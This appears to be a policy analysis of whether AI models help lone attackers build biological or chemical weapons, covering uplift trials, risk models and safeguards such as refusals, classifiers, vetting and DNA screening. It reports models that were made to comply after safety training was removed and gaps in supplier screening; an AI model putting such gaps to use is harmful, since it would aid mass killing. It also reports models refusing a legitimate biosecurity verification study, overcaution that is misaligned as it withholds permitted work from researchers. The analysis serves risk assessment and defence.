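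The people, models and scoring all differed, so the table can't show an exact rate of decline. But Hong and colleagues offer a plausible reason for a decline. Novices could get step-by-step instructions from the models, but often couldn't recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. On a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

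Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description.

Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that researchers exaggerate how much of an obstacle practical skill is. It also found that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. If so, the advice has improved, but only another laboratory trial could show how many novices can follow it.

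### What the newest models can do

Models have improved a good deal since those trials. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of solving problems in laboratory work, virologists answered about 22 per cent of questions correctly and the best model in the original study answered 43.8 per cent. Mythos Preview scored about 57 per cent in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 per cent for OpenAI's newest model, with the biological classifiers off and counting only the questions the model answered.

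In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored 28 per cent on the same test. A novice who copied GPT-6.2 Astra's answers would now score more than twice that, if nothing blocked them. Newer models have therefore probably overtaken both the 2024 and 2026 results on written questions. They may also have overtaken the laboratory result, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of that experiment with newer models. The improvement is uneven, since SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two of its other tests. SecureBio also saw no sudden jump in biological ability.

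AI companies publish their own judgements in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model is past CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It is past CB-2 if it could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic treats its models as past CB-1 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

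OpenAI has a similar threshold, called High, for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave both GPT-6.2 models this rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI can give this rating without having seen a novice succeed. It rated an earlier product High as a precaution, and wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in this way.

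Once a company assumes that its models can help novices, it has less reason to keep measuring how much they help. The newest exercises mostly involve experts. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes one such exercise from the Mythos 5.2 system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked for up to 16 hours on scenarios involving either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which details mattered.

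Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have crossed the threshold. The exercise is also limited as evidence about unskilled attackers, because experts could notice the model's poor judgement and work around it, which a teenager couldn't do.

OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas from an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. This is reassuring about skilled attackers who want something new, but less relevant to unskilled ones, since Anthropic's first threshold concerns weapons that people already know how to make.

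### Would the attackers do as well as the volunteers?

Researchers often don't say what sort of attacker a test is meant to represent. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) argues that they should specify this before they begin, and proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

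The volunteers in the laboratory trial were far better placed on most of these than an attacker from the true crime community. They were all adults, 81 per cent were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They received hourly pay, a bonus for completing the study and four hours of training in using AI. The researchers gave them a safe laboratory, working equipment and materials. The Southport attacker, by contrast, was 15 when he started working on his toxin at home.

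The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy anything, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one project. Even a large uplift at one stage can leave an attacker with a small chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that he has a 5 per cent chance of getting a laboratory and materials, and then a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at the laboratory work. His chance of doing both is one in 400. If AI tripled his chance in the laboratory and did nothing else, his chance of doing both would rise to about one in 130, and anything he had to do afterwards could lower his overall chance further.

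The trial may underestimate an attacker in other ways. Participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the subject at home, whereas someone obsessed with killing might keep going for years. Participants were also doing a summer job for an hourly wage, and hatred could make a person work harder than that wage would, although it could just as easily make him reckless.

Stability is harder to judge, since no ethical trial could recruit people because they were suicidal or violent. The volunteers attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Many of the attackers had dropped out of school or lost jobs, so they seem unlikely to have been as reliable. Amodei's "disturbed loner" would probably do worse than the volunteers in either group, and AI would have to make up for much more than missing knowledge.

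### Knowledge, troubleshooting and persistence

AI helps most clearly with knowledge. It can find a relevant paper, explain it in plain language and answer questions about it. But books and websites already provide this kind of help, and five people in the laboratory trial completed the central tasks with the internet alone. They had a stocked laboratory, so knowledge is probably not the main thing an attacker at home would lack.

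Practical troubleshooting matters more because laboratory work often goes wrong. The newest models have also most clearly passed human experts in written tests of this skill. But a novice must first notice a problem and then describe it well enough to get a useful answer. In the laboratory trial, about 60 per cent of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyse. Those who uploaded more images, or used the models more heavily, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

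AI did not make up for differences in ability. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the link was nearly as strong in the AI group, though less certain. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If they are right, AI will make students and technicians capable before it does the same for disturbed loners. If Amodei is also right about skill and motive, those first people would be less dangerous than the ones he fears most.

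Helping someone persist for months is the least studied kind of help, and could be the most important for people who give up easily. There is little sign so far that AI provides it. Both groups in the laboratory trial reported similar effort and frustration. Thirteen people in the AI group dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 12 in the internet group. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices showed frustration more often in answers they wrote with AI than in those written without it, even though they were more confident with AI.

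However, paid volunteers have a reason to turn up even when discouraged, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot would keep an isolated person working without pay or a schedule on a project he chose himself.

### What agents change

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. This could remove one obstacle that novices faced in the trials, their own poor use of AI. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 25 per cent, while a model working alone scored 49 per cent. The novices made the result worse, probably by overruling good answers or asking the wrong questions. An agent that does the planning gives them fewer chances to do so.

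Agents could also do much of the tedious work that Amodei expects to put off disturbed people. An agent can keep track of a long plan, check results and suggest what to do next. The attacker would need less patience for reading and planning but would still need it for the physical work, unless machines did that too.

Some machines can already do laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand, and computer-written instructions that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a simulated project, described by Turner, in which the model had to plan weeks of work on harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result in this test would be worrying.

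The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which a teenager with a grudge doesn't have. For now, laboratory automation would help an employee or student with legitimate access much more than someone working alone at home. Chan and colleagues treat such insiders as a separate danger because insiders can get around the usual checks. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the five worrying biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved scientists. If automated laboratories became cheap and anyone could hire one remotely, the results of the 2025 trial would be a poor guide to what a novice could do.

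### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Nearly all uplift research is about biology. A small amount of a contagious agent could in principle cause a very large outbreak, so much of what stops an attacker is a lack of skill and knowledge, and AI can supply some of both. Toxins such as ricin aren't contagious, so the amount matters as it does with a chemical.

A chemical attack takes materials as well as knowledge, and AI can't supply the materials. The number of people an attacker can harm depends on how much of the substance he has and how well he can spread it. Ideas for poisons are not scarce. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery model to list toxic molecules and got tens of thousands of candidates within hours, but somebody would still have to make them. People with little schooling have poisoned others without AI, so AI may add little to small attacks.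 It could matter more for an attacker who wanted to go from a few victims to hundreds, but he would need more material and better equipment, and would have more chances to injure himself or attract attention.

Access to materials limits radiological attacks even more, because the attacker needs a strong radioactive source and better advice doesn't get him one. AI might help him choose a target or frighten the public, but it probably wouldn't turn a weak source into a mass-casualty weapon.

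A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments guard both closely, and producing either takes a large industrial effort. AI might help a state that has a programme to produce them, but it would be almost no help to a lone attacker, who couldn't use even a perfect design without the material.

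## Which matters more, how many such people there are or what they can do?

For weapons that could kill thousands, what these people can do probably matters more than how many of them there are, because AI could change their abilities by a much larger factor than affluence could change their number. The answer also depends on how many of them would ever choose such a weapon, which nobody knows to within a factor of 100.

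### A simple model

Multiplying four quantities gives the number of successful mass-casualty attacks to expect in a year:

N × q × s × (1 − d)

N is the number of people who want to kill indiscriminately. q, or propensity, is the share of them who choose a mass-casualty weapon in a given year and persist with it. s is their chance of success if nobody interferes, which uplift increases, and d is the chance that somebody stops them.

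Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that N is 1,000, q is 1 per cent, s is 0.1 per cent and d is 50 per cent. Ten people a year would then persist with such a weapon, and there would be 0.005 successful attacks a year, or an average of one every 200 years. The table changes these numbers one at a time and then together, and assumes that attacks are independent of one another.

| Change | Attacks a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
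|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5% |
| N doubles | 0.01 | 10% |
| s triples | 0.015 | 14% |
| q rises to 5% | 0.025 | 22% |
| All three | 0.15 | 78% |

Doubling any of N, q or s doubles the risk, so their relative importance depends on how far each could change. In this example, s could rise a thousandfold and q a hundredfold before reaching 100 per cent. Stopping no attempts instead of half would only double the risk, but stopping 95 per cent would cut it by nine-tenths.

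Affluence would have to triple N to have as much effect as a tripling of s. In the earlier invented example, doubling the share of people who lack a sense of purpose at most doubled the number of attackers. Tripling that number would require something like automation leaving half the population without a purpose. That would probably take decades, whereas AI companies release more capable models every few months.

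### When motive and skill are linked

The example uses one average value of s for everybody, which hides the motive-ability gap. Suppose instead that 10 of the 1,000 would-be attackers are skilled and each have a 10 per cent chance of success, while the rest have none. The average is still 0.1 per cent. Now suppose AI gives each unskilled person a 1 per cent chance and doesn't help the skilled ones.

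| Skilled people among the 1,000 | Attacks a year before AI | Attacks a year with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (skill and motive rarely meet) | 0.0005 | 0.050 | About 100 times |
| 10 (no link) | 0.005 | 0.055 | 11 times |
| 100 (skill and motive often meet) | 0.05 | 0.095 | About 2 times |

With a strong negative link between skill and motive, there would be one attack in 2,000 years without AI and one in 20 years with it. In this example, skilled people are no more murderous with AI than without it, but their restraint matters much less because an attacker no longer needs to be skilled. If Amodei is right that skill and motive seldom go together, this helps explain why the past was safe, but it would offer little protection once unskilled people had a real chance of succeeding.

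In the closest published model, more skilled people are assumed to be more likely to attempt an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that a lone actor or a group of up to five people would start an epidemic that killed more than 10,000. Righetti assumed that people with a doctorate in laboratory biology are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try to make a virus for this purpose in a given year. Biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible and have a better chance of success, which makes an attempt more attractive. The suspect in the anthrax letters case was also a scientist.

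Amodei and Righetti disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei is describing who wants to kill at random (N), while Righetti estimates who would try this weapon (N times q). Biologists could be less murderous than other people and still account for more of the attempts, because a murderous person without training would be unlikely to think of using it. In that case, AI could raise q among untrained people just by making the idea seem practical.

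### Righetti's estimates

Righetti considered a hypothetical AI that enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped them to plan an attack. With that year's models, the 2025 laboratory trial found no gain of this size. The estimates are for people who could afford the equipment, without any new safeguards:

| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work, before and after | Attempts per million people a year, before and after |
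|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 0.3, then 0.3 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 0.03, then 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 0.01, then 0.02 |

The chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent a year to about 1 per cent. The second figure is a very rough guess, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five people with excellent forecasting records reviewed the model, and their typical answers were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. They had read Righetti's draft first, which may have moved their answers towards his. The estimates cover lone actors with any motive, so the risk from nihilists alone must be lower.

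The number of people able to make and use a virus rose elevenfold, but the risk rose only sevenfold, because Righetti assumed that the newly able people were less likely to try. Righetti also assumed that attempts by people without a doctorate would double once success became easier. Without that doubling, the risk would rise roughly fourfold. So in this model, the risk rises mainly because more people are capable, and partly because easier success makes people more willing to try.

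Righetti also changed the figures for science graduates, separately and together. The model's starting estimate is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 per cent leaves the total below 10,000, and raising their rate of attempts to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. Capable AI would therefore be more dangerous in a society where more people want to kill, even if the increase in their number would hardly matter without it.

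### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

An attack also consists of many steps, and s is the chance of getting through all of them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled this as a chain in *Who Should We Fear More*. They assumed that powerful actors are rare and weak ones very common, and that an actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for the weak and then rising steeply with power. They found that if an attack occurred, the culprit would probably be a very powerful actor, despite the rarity of such actors. That could be a skilled insider, but it could also be a government.

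In a simplified example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. On average, about 0.1 weak actors and 5.9 strong ones would get through five steps, compared with 10 weak actors and about 7 strong ones for three steps. Removing two steps would therefore make the weak group 100 times as successful but the strong group only slightly more successful.

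Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as a source of risk when an attack requires fewer steps. Righetti's figures, multiplied out, show the same shift, with people with biology doctorates accounting for roughly three-quarters of the risk today but only about a fifth once AI can coach everyone else. A biological attack today is therefore more likely to come from an insider than from a disturbed teenager, but that could change even if the number of disturbed teenagers stays the same.

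Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most. An AI that made all the other steps easy would then add little. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that one step, finding out how a new agent would spread, is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it. Spread depends mostly on the world the agent enters, so nobody could predict it from the design, however intelligent their AI. Finding out would take a large programme, which rules out poorly resourced attackers.

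If Montague is right, a lone nihilist's chance of causing a global catastrophe with a new agent is close to zero, and would still be close to zero if it tripled. But the claim that such an attack is this difficult rests on theory, not measurement. It also applies less to an attack with a known disease, which defenders would understand better.

### What the absence of attacks can show

No lone nihilist is known to have started an epidemic. If such attacks occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So n years without an attack are evidence, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that the rate is below about 3/n a year.

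Fifty years without an attack would therefore suggest a rate below 0.06 a year, or less than one attack every 17 years or so. It would take 600 years without an attack to show that the rate was below the 0.005 in the worked example. Even at that example's worst-case rate of 0.15 a year, there would be a 22 per cent chance of a decade without an attack.

The calculation also holds only if the rate stays the same. Years when nobody untrained could have succeeded are poor evidence about years when AI might help them, and the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT are only enough to rule out rates above about 0.75 a year. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

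A record of few attacks limits only the product of the four factors, so it can't show whether a low q or a low s has kept attacks rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity mostly to technological limits and holds that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons. That fits either explanation, since terrorists may avoid these weapons because they are difficult.

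Attempts are more informative than successes, because people can try and fail. In the worked example, ten people a year persist with a mass-casualty weapon, or 200 over 20 years. The public record contains far fewer nihilists than that, so the example probably sets N times q too high, unless most attempts stay hidden, which they might. Righetti counted about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, public records omit at least 29 out of 30 such people.

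### Objections to multiplying

The factors affect one another. An attacker who is competent in a laboratory is probably also better at avoiding the police, which raises the expected number of attacks even when the averages stay the same. Suppose that five of the ten persistent attackers have a 0.2 per cent chance of success and are never caught, while the other five have no chance and are always caught. The average s is still 0.1 per cent and the average d still 50 per cent, but the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, twice the original figure.

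Ability also affects persistence. Righetti estimated from past plots and expert surveys that, of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about 32 per cent would still be working after three months and 8 per cent after a year. If AI shortened a year's work to three months, four times as many people would stay to the end. An increase in s would then also increase q, which a study that measured only success among paid volunteers would miss.

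Attackers also copy one another, so attacks aren't independent. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. One notorious biological attack could raise q for years.

Severity is a bigger problem, because the formula counts an attack that kills 20 people the same as one that kills 20 million. Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model that treats how often events happen and how much harm each one does as separate quantities. One attack in 200 years that killed a million people would average 5,000 deaths a year, far more than the fame-seeking shooters have caused. The average depends heavily on the worst cases. In most of the sources Righetti compared, the average epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million reduces this to between 0.4 million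 and 1.1 million.

The most common kinds of attacker may also be the least likely to cause the worst outcomes. It would therefore be better to run the model separately for each weapon and each kind of attacker, but the data are barely good enough for a single run covering all of them.

### Which numbers deserve research?

Propensity deserves the most attention because its plausible values vary so widely. If q were 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the worked example would give one attack every 20,000 years, and a tenfold increase in s would still give only one every 2,000 years. Researchers could look for abandoned plans in the notes, devices and chatbot histories of people arrested for ordinary attacks. Righetti expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other factors, but thinks government agencies with private information may be able to reduce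 it further.

The chance of success is easier to study. Companies could pay for another laboratory trial with current models and include people who are free to give up, since persistence matters so much. Estimates of this chance also go out of date fastest, so one trial every few years isn't enough.

Even proof that affluence doubles N would change estimates of the danger of AI-assisted mass killing less than learning that q is ten times higher or lower than people thought. For attacks with guns and knives, N matters more. Almost anyone can already carry out such an attack, so AI can't raise s by much, and doubling the number of people who want to kill strangers would probably lead to about twice as many attacks.

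## Which limits on AI and on materials would stop them?

Someone who wanted AI's help with a biological weapon would first face a model trained to refuse, then a classifier, and perhaps an identity check. Later they might need DNA from a company that screens its orders. These barriers should stop most impatient amateurs who depend on models that a company controls. But at the end of 2026 the barriers are mostly voluntary for companies, and most of them don't apply to models that anyone can download.

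### Trained refusals

Developers reward a model during training for declining certain requests, so that it refuses without a second system. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. The refusals mainly hinder people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. They also got in the way of another safeguard when Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, studied whether AI could help DNA companies check their customers. They had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

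*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes the broadest recent test, a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. The group graded nearly 2,500 answers to harmful requests from 27 models. Four were closed models, available only through the developer's own service, and 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. Around a third of the answers were of real use for building a weapon or preparing a mass killing, beyond what a normal web search would provide. Even when the user openly stated a wish to cause harm, the models complied 17 per cent of the time.

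These averages are a poor guide to what most people's chatbots would do, because they give a model with a handful of users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions. Outsiders had also removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, and those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts, leaving them out would lower the one-third figure to about 28 per cent at the lowest, so they don't account for most of the compliance.

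Hadley regards all the figures as lower bounds because each prompt got only one try and nobody argued with a refusal. That is true for a persistent user, but a single try may be the more realistic test for someone who gives up after the first refusal.

The differences between models matter more than the average. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. *Killer Apps*, a March 2026 report on chatbots and violent attacks, found an even wider spread. According to dev.ua, Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused to help plan attacks, while two other products helped in 97 and 100 per cent of their answers. Companies can clearly train models to refuse such requests, and some haven't. Such training matters for attacks with guns and knives too, although a person needs little advice to carry those out.

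Neither result shows how a model behaves over weeks of conversation with a lonely person who admires school shooters. The Christchurch Call Foundation is developing a benchmark of simulated conversations about violent radicalisation with a partner organisation, as described in Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

### Classifiers

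Amodei accepts that people can get round any model's training, so in mid-2025 Anthropic added a second defence, a classifier that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. A company can update a classifier when it finds a weakness, without retraining the main model.

Running a second model as a filter costs money. Amodei puts the cost at close to 5 per cent of total spending on inference (the computing needed to answer users) for some of Anthropic's models. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be attacker will also sometimes stop a vaccine researcher, because both can ask the same thing about a virus.

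The evidence that classifiers work comes largely from the companies that run them. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic had generally found its classifiers highly robust, even against sophisticated attempts to defeat them. By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

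The wording suggests that the required standard had risen, not that the filters had got worse. A filter that lets through one dangerous answer in a thousand might be acceptable when the answer is of little use to a novice, but unacceptable when the model can coach him through the work. The pause is good evidence that one company will give up revenue for the sake of a filter, but it is also a reason not to assume that filters will improve as fast as models do.

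Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can lower its costs by dropping its classifiers while everyone shares the added danger. Some companies already run without them. A saving of 5 per cent seems too small to tempt a company that fears a scandal, but it could be enough for one that competes mainly on price.

### Identity checks and vetted access

A company can give ordinary users a filtered model and reserve wider access for people it has checked. Many developers have safety policies that tie access to how capable a model is. Zhang explains that a company may admit only verified users once a model crosses a lower threshold, and may withhold it from the public once it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Chan and colleagues consider control over access the most consequential safeguard for biological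 AI, since a developer can monitor users or cut them off only if it keeps control of the model.

Vetting takes up legitimate users' time and reduces their privacy. It is hardest on those who can't easily prove what they do, such as students, independent researchers and scientists at small companies.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether vetting AI users keeps attackers out. The closest evidence comes from the DNA trade, where Acelas and colleagues compared AI models with two human experts at checking 41 customers. The best AI system was right on 90.2 per cent of checks and the experts on 89.0 per cent. Having AI gather the information while a person decided on the order cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18.

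Cheap checks would remove one excuse for not vetting customers. But all 41 customers in the study were real researchers, some at institutions under sanctions. The team had found them through publications, patents and news articles, so the study tested whether a screener could confirm a genuine record, which is easier than detecting a customer who lies.

Vetting should work unusually well against the attackers discussed here, because a teenager with no laboratory, employer or publications has no credentials to show. But vetting would have done little to stop the suspect in the anthrax letters case, who had the credentials that such schemes look for.

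### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes an open-weight model can no longer monitor users, update filters or withdraw the model. Outsiders can also remove the model's refusals. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but Chan and colleagues find that this is not enough by itself, because others have partly restored the missing abilities.

Open models have been about six months to a year behind the best closed ones, according to an estimate Zhang cites. The gap can be smaller on particular skills. OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biological troubleshooting.

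The largest open models need far more computing power than people have at home. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier rather than a safety feature, because a company anywhere could host such a model and sell access to it. It is still an obstacle for a teenager, and it gives hosting companies a chance to check who their customers are.

Hospitals, universities and governments use open models to save money, protect private data and avoid depending on a foreign company, so Tech Against Terrorism (2026) opposes a ban. It instead wants safeguards where models are evaluated and distributed. Hadley asks developers to try removing their own model's safeguards before release and to publish the results. He knew of no major open release that had included such a test. Even with the test, nothing would oblige a developer to withhold a model whose safeguards proved easy to remove.

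### What the law requires of AI companies

Lawmakers have mostly asked AI companies for information. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, and the European Union's AI Act requires similar documentation and transparency. According to Zhang, governments have largely let developers choose which specific technical safeguards to use. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of models before release, with an emphasis on hacking.

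Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January that nothing required companies to keep their classifiers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and limits on the pace of development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to carry out the tests, and a way to block models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. Anthropic already does much of this, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a rival with no classifiers. That advantage is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

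### Screening DNA orders

Scientists routinely order synthetic DNA, and with the right DNA a skilled person can recreate some viruses without having a sample. A careful supplier does two checks. It compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and it verifies that the customer has a legitimate reason to want anything that matches. Checking the customer is much the more expensive part, according to estimates that Acelas and colleagues cite:

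| Check | Average cost for a gene-length order | Average cost for an order flagged as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the sequence | £0.10 | £0.53 |
| Verifying the customer | £0.95 | £73 |

Legitimate customers pay these costs through higher prices and delays, and a scientist who studies dangerous viruses will meet them again and again.

The best-known test of screening went badly, with 36 of 38 companies filling orders for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed the orders with the FBI's approval. The team's leader described the test to the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024).

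An industry body replied that the buyers had ties to known MIT laboratories (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). This is a fair point about customer checks, since a supplier should trust a known laboratory more than a stranger. The test may therefore overstate what an isolated teenager could buy. But the test can't show how many of the 36 companies noticed the sequence and decided to trust the buyer, and how many never checked the sequence.

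Screening has improved since then. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that suppliers have been able to take blinded tests from two independent organisations since October 2025, and that a broader exercise was under way to test how companies handle both sequences and customers. Researchers found that screening software could miss some AI-designed proteins and told its makers, whose revised versions caught many more. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposes that 90 per cent of suppliers identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In the MIT test, only two of the 38 companies, or about 5 per cent, turned the order down. No repeat of that test seems to be public.

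The law has changed too. In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice, and the government first issued guidance in 2010. A later requirement for federally funded buyers lapsed into uncertainty when a new executive order replaced it in 2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a firmer policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. Laboratories that receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, who have to screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

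The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. Other US laws already forbid them to send certain regulated sequences to unauthorised people, whoever pays, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. Kevin Esvelt, who led the MIT test, hopes the new policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers and so make DNA harder to get for skilled people acting alone. Another expert, Drew Endy, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

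Other countries have been no quicker. As of July 2026, Acelas and colleagues knew of none that explicitly required suppliers to check customers, and the European Union's Biotech Act was still a draft. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

DNA screening protects mainly against contagious agents. It would not have affected the Southport attacker, who made a crude toxin, and it does not cover chemicals. This gap is serious for the kinds of attacks such people have tried so far, but much smaller for attacks that could kill millions.

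### Does friction stop impatient people?

Safeguards that a determined organisation could overcome may still be worth having against people who act alone, because every refusal, form and delay gives an attacker another chance to give up. In an invented example, an unstable loner has a 30 per cent chance of quitting at each of five barriers, and a disciplined group has a 5 per cent chance. About 17 per cent of the loners would get past all five, compared with 77 per cent of the groups.

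Some evidence supports this. Righetti estimated that most people who began such a project would give up within months, and Binder found that some plotters had abandoned CBRN plots voluntarily. But nobody has measured what happens after a model refuses to help a violent person. He might lose interest or try another product.

The Southport attacker, who kept collecting weapons for more than two years, is the main counterexample. Fixation can make up for a lack of discipline, so obstacles should stop people with a passing interest in a weapon more often than people who are fixated on it.

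Someone who gives up on using a virus may decide to shoot people instead. The obstacles would then have prevented a possible epidemic but not a massacre.

### Would filters miss people with no ideology?

Filters that look for ideology would miss many of these attackers. Czerwinsky and Macdonald warned that such filters tend to depend on obvious names and slogans, and an attacker who belongs to no movement may use none of them.

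A classifier for biological weapons avoids this weakness because it screens the content of an answer, not the user's motive. Most customer checks don't depend on the customer's beliefs either. Of the five that Acelas and colleagues tested, only the sanctions-list search depends on the customer or his institution already being known as a problem, and a lone nihilist would easily pass it. The other four cover his employer, its type of institution, his email address and his relevant work, and he would probably fail most of them.

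The inference is therefore right about propaganda and attack planning but mostly wrong about mass-casualty weapons. Tech Against Terrorism's results also support this conclusion. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, where the subject alone is a warning sign, but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about topics such as planning and avoiding detection, which are harder to tell from innocent requests.

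### Threats of punishment

Under American law, making the smallpox virus without permission carries a sentence of 25 years to life in prison, as Epstein and colleagues recount. That should deter a scientist with a career and a family, but it does little to deter someone who is suicidal or expects to die in the attack, which describes most American public mass shooters.

Some of the others may have feared prison. A fame-seeker might also fear being caught early, because an arrest for a failed experiment would bring him embarrassment instead of the attention he wanted. Criminal penalties are also useful because police can arrest someone for a crime he committed while preparing, even if the threat of prison never worried him.

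Penalties can also fall on people who do have something to lose. Under the new American DNA policy, a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties rely only on universities wanting grants and suppliers wanting customers, which is much safer to assume than anything about the attacker's state of mind.

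### If AI supplies the patience

AI agents weaken the argument from impatience. In the example with five barriers, suppose an agent did enough of the tedious work to cut the loner's chance of quitting at each barrier from 30 to 10 per cent. About 59 per cent of loners would then get through, three and a half times as many as before. The disciplined groups would gain little, because most of them would have got through anyway.

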